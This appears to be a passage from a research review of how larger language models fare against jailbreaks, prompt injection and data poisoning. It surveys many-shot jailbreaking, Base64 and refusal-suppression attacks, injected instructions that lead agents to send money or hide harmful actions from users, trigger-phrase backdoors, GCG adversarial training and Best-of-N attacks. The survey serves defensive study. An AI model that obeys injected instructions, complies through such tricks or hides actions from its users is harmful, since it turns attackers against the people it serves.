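The main evidence for this is that performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of solved examples from six question sets covering logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-probability of the right answer fell as a power of the number of examples, just as it did for harmful answers.

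A shared curve is suggestive, but many different processes produce power laws. The same paper analyzes a toy model in which one component reads all n examples and passes on their average. Averaging over more examples reduces noise, and the effect of the remaining noise on the answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model can also produce this curve in a second way, because the component gives a little of its attention to the marker at the start of the prompt, and that marker's share also shrinks as 1/n. Since two different mechanisms can produce the same curve even in a toy model, the curve alone can't identify the mechanism in a real one.

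*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by tracking how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B internally represent one fixed harmful question as the number of preceding examples grows. With one example, the representation sat among those of other harmful requests, which the models refuse. It moved steadily as examples were added, and by 16 it sat among those of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that including the examples in the prompt has nearly the same effect on the model as briefly fine-tuning it on them. Their derivation assumes that the examples' combined effect is small, which is less plausible when there are hundreds of them.

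*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some evidence that harmful and harmless learning can be separated, which suggests that they don't use exactly the same mechanism. It reports that harmfulness rose as the number of examples increased from 0 to 256 in unmodified models, but stayed almost flat in two Qwen models after the researchers removed some of their weights. However, the pruned models sometimes produced degenerate or off-topic text, so part of the improvement may come from lost ability. In-context learning is still the best explanation for why many-shot jailbreaking works at all. It is less certain that it also explains the effect of size, because no one has shown that the models whose harmfulness rises fastest with more examples also learn comparable harmless tasks fastest.

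### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during ordinary safety training, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Both raised C, so the models became less likely to give a harmful answer to a question with no examples before it, but neither lowered the exponent.

They then trained models against the attack itself. In the supervised version, a model saw prompts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some not, and learned to give a good answer every time. In the reinforcement learning version, a smaller Claude 2.0 model lost reward for harmful answers to such prompts. When they tested the trained models with up to 30 examples, C had risen again, but the exponent had hardly changed and K had not changed significantly. Raising the share of attack prompts in the reinforcement learning mix to as much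 as half made no real difference.

A way to understand this comes from the account that Zhang and colleagues give of their own experiments. They treat an aligned model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each example in the prompt counting as evidence about which one applies. The evidence adds up on a scale of log-odds:

log-odds of harmful mode = starting log-odds + total evidence from the examples

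Suppose the harmful mode starts with a probability of 1% and each harmful example adds 0.5 to its log-odds. The two modes become equally likely after about 9 examples. If safety training cuts the starting probability a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs only twice as many examples, about 18. Ordinary safety training changes the starting probability, but there is no particular reason to expect it to change how much each example counts.

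The numbers in that illustration are invented, and it oversimplifies by giving every example equal weight. With equal weights, resistance would fall in a straight line at first and then exponentially. For resistance to follow a power law, later examples must add less than earlier ones, which is plausible because they increasingly repeat each other. Zhang and colleagues include a term for this overlap.

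Delaying the attack can still be useful, because it fails if it needs more examples than the context window can hold. Anil and colleagues accept that higher initial resistance might be enough for products with limited windows. However, developers keep lengthening those windows, and attackers can combine the examples with another jailbreak that lowers C and partly offsets the delay. On HarmBench, such combinations raised the attack success rate against Claude 2.0 from 31% to around 40%.

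### Changing the prompt instead

Anil and colleagues had more success with a much simpler defense. They added a short warning before and after the incoming prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. This cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of proper refusals in front of the prompt reduced it only to 54%.

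Later work suggests that much of the difference comes from where the added text sits. Chen and colleagues placed a single example of a harmful request and a refusal at different points in the prompt. Without the example, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 63.5% of HarmBench requests. The rate was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the very end, after the attacker's question. This would explain why 20 refusals at the start did so little for Claude 2.0 while a warning at both ends did so much. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) similarly reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, which comes before everything the user writes, worked well in short contexts but became less effective as the context grew. In long contexts, models with the instructions did worse than models without them.

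The refusal at the end kept working as the attack got longer. On all four models in that test, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 4.2% with anything from 32 to 256 harmful examples. Scores on seven ordinary benchmarks fell by less than one point. It is unclear which prompt length produced the starting figure of 63.5%, because Chen and colleagues give 32 examples in one place and 64 in another. They also measured success with a classifier that looks for harmful content, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* warns that such classifiers can count text that a model has merely copied from the attacker's examples. That could inflate the success rates, but it is unlikely to account for a fall from 63.5% to 4.2%.

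Neither the warning nor the final refusal has been tested much against attackers who know about it. An attacker who expects a warning could write examples in which the assistant reads the warning and complies anyway. Developers also have to think of these safeguards and add them, since the models that learned fastest from harmful examples did not become robust on their own.

### Can training flatten the curve?

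Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), one of whom had worked on the original study, reported a result that seems to contradict it. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite reply, and others were ordinary chats or harmless pattern-learning tasks. They also assumed that the company running the model strips out the special tokens that separate user from assistant, so attackers have to invent their own labels.

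With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model almost never gave a harmful or insulting answer. Fine-tuning also changed the exponent, and on three of the four test sets, extra examples no longer reduced resistance. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than the original. At least in this model, training can therefore suppress harmful in-context learning and keep the harmless kind.

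The two studies used training attacks of very different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 65 but tested with no more than 48, because the model's window held only 8,192 tokens. Their model was therefore never tested on attacks longer than its longest training prompts. Training may flatten the curve over the range it covers and leave it sloping beyond that. If so, a developer whose model has a million-token window would need some extremely long training prompts.

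Even within the tested range, the curve on the fourth set still sloped downward. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the jailbreak would start to work on the fine-tuned model there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times its context window. On that set, fine-tuning provides a very useful delay but does not prevent the jailbreak.

The studies also found different effects from fake labels, which weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B but strengthened it somewhat on Claude 2.0, without changing the exponent. The attack on Claude 2.0 may have grown stronger because safety training had not covered conversations in an unfamiliar format. A defense that relies on removing the real labels should therefore be tested on each model.

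Other kinds of training have had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MUSE, a method that trains models on attacks spread over several turns. It cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking against Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 25.0%, but the share of innocent requests the model refused on one benchmark rose from 9% to 28%.

### Do the examples do the damage, or the length?

All of this assumes that the model learns from the content of the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found reasons to doubt that. They attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the text before the harmful question.

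In one experiment, the same context window held 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of examples. Other experiments replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, a single exchange repeated hundreds of times, or meaningless placeholder text. These substitutes often worked as well as the harmful examples and sometimes better, especially on the Llama models.

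Meaningless text contains no pattern of compliance to learn, so learning to comply can't fully explain these results. Kim and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable to the meaningless text. Some of the disadvantage of size may therefore come from how larger models handle very long inputs rather than how well they learn from examples.

However, the prompts in these experiments also included an instruction before the filler that gave the model a secret role, which is already a kind of jailbreak. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted and became vulnerable chiefly near the maximum length. In the main experiments, then, length may have weakened the models' defenses against the secret-role instruction. The success rate also didn't follow a power law or climb steadily as it had for Claude 2.0, but peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again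 near the limit.

There is good evidence that content matters in shorter prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of examples at eight and changed how many were harmful. Against GPT-5.4, with text only, the success rate was 12.2% when two of the eight were harmful and 35.7% when all were, compared with 10.8% when there were no examples. Eight examples take up about the same space whether they are harmful or not, so length can't explain the difference. It is also hard to explain by length why examples about discrimination don't help with deception.

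Harmful examples and context length probably both weaken refusal. The examples seem to account for most of the effect in short prompts, while very long contexts weaken refusal whatever they contain. The balance between the two matters for defense, because a filter that searches for harmful examples would miss a prompt padded with placeholder text, and a model trained only to resist harmful examples might fail to refuse it.

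### Do current models still show the effect?

The large commercial models of 2024 and 2025 were much harder to jailbreak this way than small open-weight ones. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% against Llama 3.1 8B. More examples still helped the attacker, with success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rising to 10.7% and 12.1% as the number of examples increased from 32 to 256.

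Those models are almost certainly larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but these figures don't establish that the size result has reversed, because the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of two years of work on the problem. The models come from different developers, who had known about the attack for some time. Anthropic briefed other AI companies before it published, and it had already added defenses to its own systems. The commercial models may also have filters around them.

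The evidence for newer models covers only short prompts. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples in the prompt from 0 to 12, the success rate of text attacks rose from 10.8% to 46.9% against GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% against Gemini 3.5. The high rates with no examples suggest that many of the requests were mild or the judge was lenient, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. Harmful examples still make attacks on at least these two current models more likely to succeed.

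Claude models did far better in a different test. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed disguises on 7,826 harmful requests. One of the disguises put a few examples before the request. Together, the six succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Claude Fable 5. Even if all of these successes came from the disguise with examples, it worked on at most about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5. But a few examples did little to Claude 2.0 either, so this test doesn't show what several hundred would do. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test with that many examples on a current frontier model.

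## Which other strengths of larger models can attackers use?

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Larger models usually understand more kinds of input, follow instructions more reliably and learn more from each piece of training data. Attackers can use these abilities too, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to attack overall.

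### Two causes that growth may not remove

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which also appear in NIST's taxonomy. They designed attacks around each cause and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the most capable models of early 2023.

The researchers tried to make a model's objectives compete by telling it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. Instruction training teaches a model to follow harmless requests like this, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. Against GPT-4, the attack worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a plain greeting. A second attack, which banned the usual phrases of refusal, worked on 8 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The numbers are small,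 but both comparisons suggest that the attacks worked because they created a conflict between the model's objectives.

For mismatched generalization, they used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Models see Base64 in pretraining but probably almost never in safety training. The same 32 requests gave these success rates on GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo:

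| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play template | 97% | 75% |
| A hostile system prompt | 88% | 53% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 3% | 34% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 resisted the simpler attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against Base64 only because it couldn't read it, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because GPT-4 had also had extensive safety training. That training makes the Base64 result more striking, since GPT-4 answered the encoded requests despite its better record on ordinary harmful ones.

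Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not remove either cause. Competing objectives come from the training objective. The reinforcement learning behind GPT-4 rewards well-rated answers but also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the base model or getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The same trade-off applies to a larger model trained this way. Mismatched generalization could get worse as models gain abilities. GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they suggested that GPT-5 might. Attackers can also combine tricks, so the number of cases to defend against could grow much faster than the number of abilities.

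This argument shows that scale doesn't guarantee robustness, but scale may still help. A larger model may extend its safety training to more unfamiliar inputs, just as it extends its other skills, and it may get better at both of two competing goals. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 models that Howe and colleagues tested became more robust with size. The effect of scale depends on whether the range of inputs a model can interpret grows faster than the range on which it behaves safely, and that has to be measured.

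Later experiments have found cases where models understand requests that their safety training doesn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. In 2025, researchers also reported that an attack relying on the target's own reasoning succeeded more often on the larger models in several families.

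Blocking known attacks one by one also leaves a model vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play template, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one other attack worked on each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may too.

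### Following the wrong instructions

Prompt injection exploits a more basic skill, the ability to follow instructions. People want models to have this ability, but it can also lead a model to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

Early evidence that this skill could become a weakness came from a contest that offered prize money for examples of inverse scaling, where results get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 entries. In one, a model has to repeat or capitalize each sentence it receives and ignore any instructions inside. After several ordinary examples, it receives a sentence that contains a command, and it fails if it carries out the command instead of repeating or capitalizing it.

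McKenzie and colleagues scored each model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right continuation. The smallest models did badly. Performance peaked at around 10^21 operations of training compute, then declined in every family. The smallest models probably couldn't do the task, medium ones copied the pattern, and the largest were capable enough to follow the command. At large scale, the models with the highest losses came from two families that had extra training to act as helpful assistants.

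However, loss can exaggerate the decline. If the right word's probability falls from 30% to 5%, loss rises from 1.2 to 3.0, even if the model's top choice is wrong both times. Most of the models had also only been pretrained, so they hadn't been taught whose instructions take priority. On some of the other winning tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest models, so a trend among small models may reverse in either direction.

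The pattern was less regular in a more realistic task. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, asked models to translate 817 questions. Each question began with a sentence telling the model to answer it instead. They tested six families, ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters:

| Family | Resistance to the injection as size increased |
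|---|---|
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | No clear trend |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | From English into German and French, rose at first and then fell sharply |
| Llama 2, no sample translation | Fell |
| Llama 2, one sample translation | Rose, or dipped slightly and recovered |
| Llama 2 chat | Fell and then recovered |

A single sample translation removed Llama 2's decline with size. Two later OpenAI models also did much better than earlier ones of the same size, which Sun and Miceli-Barone think may be due to training on code. Their measure was crude because it counted any output ending in a question mark as a translation. Without a sample, Llama 2 also got worse with size when there was no injection, so its inverse scaling may have little to do with attacks.

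### Are weak agents safe or just incompetent?

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a banking service. Injections are more dangerous for agents because the attacker can use those tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, chat channels, travel services and banks. It combined these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. The injected text posed as an important message from the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task first. A program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached.

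More capable agents tended to be easier to attack. The first two columns of figures below come from the benchmark, and the third is the attack success rate divided by the share of ordinary tasks the agent solved.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Attack success rate | Attack success ÷ tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 8% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 20% | 58% |
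| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 12% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63% | 29% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 48% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 34% | 43% |

Debenedetti and colleagues call this a form of inverse scaling but add that it may not be surprising, because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task even when the injection has fooled it. GPT-4o also failed at one difficult goal, which required it to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It often did only one of the two, and the attack never fully succeeded.

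An agent's ability to carry out injections can matter a lot. For example, a hypothetical agent, Elm, might obey more injections than another, Fir, but be much worse at carrying them out.

| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Injections it tries to obey | 40% | 25% |
| Attacker's tasks it can complete | 25% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Attack success ÷ tasks it can complete | 40% | 25% |

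By the measured rate, Fir is twice as vulnerable. Dividing by competence recovers how often each agent was fooled and reverses the ranking.

Dividing the real attack success rates by the number of ordinary tasks solved weakens the trend considerably. The rank correlation between ordinary tasks solved and attack success falls from 0.79 to 0.33. Llama 3 70B goes from sixth most vulnerable to second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to sixth. The correction is rough, because an attacker's task may be much easier or harder than the user's, and the division itself tends to make capable agents look better. Still, competence could account for a good part of the inverse scaling.

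*AgentDojo*'s raw attack success rates are still useful, because an attacker gains little from an agent that tries to send money and fails. But an agent that is safe because it can't complete the attacker's task loses that protection when its developer makes it more capable.

The same confusion arises on real web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which covers 5,200 runs, warns that when attacks on raw page code had low success, the model had often failed before producing anything usable. Injections worked much more often when the software reduced the page to plain text. The page's format mattered more than the model's size alone.

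*AgentDojo* also suggests a limit to the idea of safety-capability parity, since a simple restriction can sometimes protect a sophisticated model. One defense makes GPT-4o choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, then takes away the rest. An agent that only has to read emails then can't send any. This cut the attack success rate from around half to 7.5% without having to detect the injection. The defense can't help in the 17% of test cases where the user's task requires the same tools as the attack.

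### From inverse scaling to a weak advantage

By 2026, more capable models no longer looked easier to attack with prompt injections, but they were only slightly more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organizers hid. The scenarios covered ordinary tool use, programming and operating a computer through its screen. To win, a participant usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply.

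Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37.

Models with higher scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, were slightly harder to attack. The correlation was −0.31, but with only 13 models, that could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.74, a strong advantage for capable models, to about +0.29, a slight disadvantage. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi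 K2.

Within a model family, more capable models were sometimes more robust. The attack success rate fell as capability increased, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Incompetence probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it would make the weaker models look safer. But three models from one developer are a small sample, and only Haiku ran with extended reasoning on.

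The participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes. Replaying 2,679 successful attacks on every model gave a more even comparison. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Attacks that had worked on it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls, and it needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That suggests a weakness in how developers generally teach models to follow instructions.

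Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, published in October, tested longer jobs in which an agent types commands to fix software or manage files. They planted injections in places such as file names, configuration files and program output. Across 26,220 runs without added defenses, the average success rate for 19 models was 19.6%. Larger models did better in some families and worse in others:

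| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) | 29.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion) | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 (Nano and full versions) | 8.4% | 26.3% |

GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as necessary steps in the job and carried them out along with the user's work, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Competence explains only part of the gap between the two GPT-5 models. Without attacks, Nano completed 65.0% of the jobs and GPT-5 completed 92.5%. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its completion rate gives 13% for Nano and 28% for GPT-5, so the larger model still looks about twice as vulnerable.

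The same division gives an impossible rate of 171% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which completed 17.5% of the ordinary jobs but fell for 29.9% of the attacks. Many of the attackers' tasks must have been easier than the jobs, and the judge also counted attacks that influenced the agent without fully succeeding. A proper correction would measure how often each agent can complete the attacker's task when openly asked to do it.

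Newer models were not consistently safer either. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5 (12.6%), but more often than against the older Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, because its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as robustness. Across 16 of the models, not including GPT-5, the correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, close to the figure from the competition.

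Results also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 102 worked again. Some would have failed regardless of the software, since a successful attack may fail when repeated. In the March competition, attacks also often failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model.

*RIPA* (2026), which tested injections against robots controlled by language models, illustrates why size alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. A 70-billion-parameter Llama followed every kind of injection in all 100 runs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama never followed a direct order to ignore its instructions, but it was fully vulnerable to two injections that imitated the structure of its prompt. The models came from different releases, so their training may explain the difference.

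The findings from 2023 and 2024 therefore don't show that more capable models are always easier to inject. The early trend arose partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task, and developers have since had time to train models against injections. But the later correlations are too weak to justify relying on capability for protection.

### Fast learning and poisoned data

Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each example. If so, that helps defenders who use adversarial training, but it also helps attackers who can tamper with the training data. This tampering, called data poisoning, differs from a jailbreak because it changes the model's weights.

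Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 safety-trained models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. In one experiment, the harmful examples were helpful answers to harmful requests. After five passes through the data, harmfulness scores had generally increased more for larger models than for smaller ones. A high score also required the answer to be specific and convincing. The trend was statistically significant in this experiment and in a second one with politically biased articles. In a third, which trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, the trend was in the same direction but was not significant.

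Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues note that its 2-billion-parameter model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the pattern may reflect that model's vulnerability more than the larger models' robustness.

Those experiments kept the percentage of poison the same for every model. An attacker who plants documents on the web controls how many there are, but not what share of the training data they make up. Larger models train on far more text, which should dilute the planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger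 phrase.

At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

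In the pretraining experiments, the backdoor made models produce gibberish rather than harmful answers, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

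## If attackers and defenders both spend more compute, who gains?

Developers can also defend a model by using its ability to learn quickly, through adversarial training. Adversarial training, like an attack, takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute each side uses on the same models, so their data can show who gains when both use more.

### Training against an attack that keeps up

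They began with classifiers that they had already fine-tuned on a task, such as telling spam from ordinary mail, and repeated four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, searching for suffixes that fool the model as it currently stands.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool, which grows with each round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the original clean data, and train the model to label them all correctly.
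4. Save a copy of the model and start again.

Attacked examples make up at most 80% of each draw. The draw favors examples that are recent or that the model still gets badly wrong. As the model improves, it becomes harder to fool with GCG, so Howe and colleagues raised the number of search steps from about 8 in the first round to 64 in the last.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The attacks in the five-round tests used 128 search steps, twice the maximum used in training. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed level or rose.

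Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs, because each round uses more compute on a larger model. To keep total compute roughly similar across models, Howe and colleagues gave their largest model 5 rounds and their smallest 60.

### What does doubling the defense buy?

For each saved copy of a model, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted this attack compute against the compute already spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that

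attack compute needed = k × (defense compute)^s,

where k sets the height of the line and s is its slope. If the slope is 1 and both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%. All the slopes they measured were below 1, so when both sides doubled, the attacker gained.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. A defender who doubles the training compute forces the attacker to spend only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much. An attacker who has also doubled the budget then has about 40% more than the attack requires. The table gives the same calculation for other slopes, along with what it takes to offset a tenfold increase by the attacker:

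| Slope | If defense compute doubles, the attacker needs | If attack compute rises tenfold, the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 7 times |

The slope describes how fast the defender's returns diminish, but who gains also depends on how much compute each side needs to begin with. On the Spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded about 50% of the time. Adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute cut this to under 10%. That training took only as much compute as attacking ten emails, and the developer does it once, while the attacker uses more compute for every email.

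A jailbreaker may do better than that, because a universal jailbreak found in one search can be reused for many requests. Howe and colleagues ran a separate search for each input, so their plot better describes an attacker with one particular target than one who wants a reusable technique.

The attack success rate also kept rising smoothly with attack compute after adversarial training. Attackers needed more compute to reach the same success rate as before the training, but they could still reach it.

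### Could larger models tip the balance?

Howe and colleagues think that defenders might still win in the long run. In their results, the same amount of defense compute forces an attacker to use more compute when the model is larger. If that trend continues as models grow, attacking a single input will eventually take more compute than all of the model's adversarial training.

Some of the upward shift comes from model size alone. If a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and takes the same number of steps to attack, each round and each step uses ten times as much compute. Its point on the plot therefore moves tenfold to the right and tenfold up. On a line with a slope of 0.5, a tenfold move to the right goes with only a 3.2-fold rise, so the larger model's line sits about three times higher even though the ratio of attack compute to defense compute hasn't changed.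 The defender gains only if the larger model needs fewer rounds or takes more steps to break.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used data released by Howe and colleagues and found signs of a real gain. Canale registered the method before examining any results, then calculated how much defense compute each Pythia model needed to reduce attack success on Spam to 10%. The attack always had 128 steps, and a model's accuracy on clean examples had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

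Across eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the defense compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defense compute, while 128 attack steps on it took ten times as much compute. Attack compute thus grew by about 2.5 times as much as defense compute, which favored the defender. Defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one was too uncertain to pass the test Canale had registered.

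The number of training rounds also varied with model size, which weakens this result. The smallest models had many rounds against an attack that strengthened slowly, which probably made them appear to need more defense compute than they did. The four smallest models shared the same schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.87) is too imprecise to settle the question. Canale also found weak evidence, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), that defense compute rises faster with size among the larger models. If this trend is real and continues, the exponent could pass 1, and defense compute would grow as a share of pretraining compute.

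The models in both analyses are also far from frontier assistants in size and task. The largest model that Howe and colleagues adversarially trained has 11.6 billion parameters and chooses between two labels. Neither study used adversarial training to protect a model that writes free text. Results at the 2% threshold are also fragile because each test used at most 500 examples, so about ten successes determine where a point falls on the plot.

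A better defense might also change the slopes. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that searching for attacks in a model's internal representations takes less compute. They did not test whether that would give the defender a slope above 1.

### What happens when the attack changes?

The plot assumes that the developer trained against the attack that the model will later face. Howe and colleagues also tested what happens when those attacks differ:

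| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | BEAST suffix | Models of every size became more robust |
| Random suffix | GCG suffix | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG suffix | GCG string 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG suffix | GCG string at the start | No model resisted reliably |

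The success against BEAST is mildly encouraging, but BEAST was the weaker attack. Training on a weak attack worked poorly against a strong one. In Canale's analysis, no model trained against random suffixes got GCG's success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

Moving the string is a better test of whether a model has learned something general. Larger models did better when the string was moved slightly, which supports the idea that they can generalize from their training to less familiar inputs. The task also mattered, since even the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could handle the string 90% of the way through on Spam, but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

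Model size made no such difference when the string was at the start, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model. The attacker needs more compute for this position, because the model has to reprocess all the text after the string each time the string changes. Still, the developer has to guess where an attacker will choose to put the string. When the attack or its position differed from those used in training, the slope was even worse for the defender.

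### How much do repeated attempts buy?

GCG uses extra compute to improve an attack, but an attacker can also try again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a method that sends the same harmful request many times, each time with small random changes to its surface form that leave it readable. The attacker stops at the first harmful answer. The method needs no access to the model's weights and almost no skill.

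"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested repeated attempts with randomly altered prompts on 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the prompt unaltered. The success rate was 41% with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% with 100 attempts and 89% with 10,000. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the way they rise with the number of attempts is still informative.

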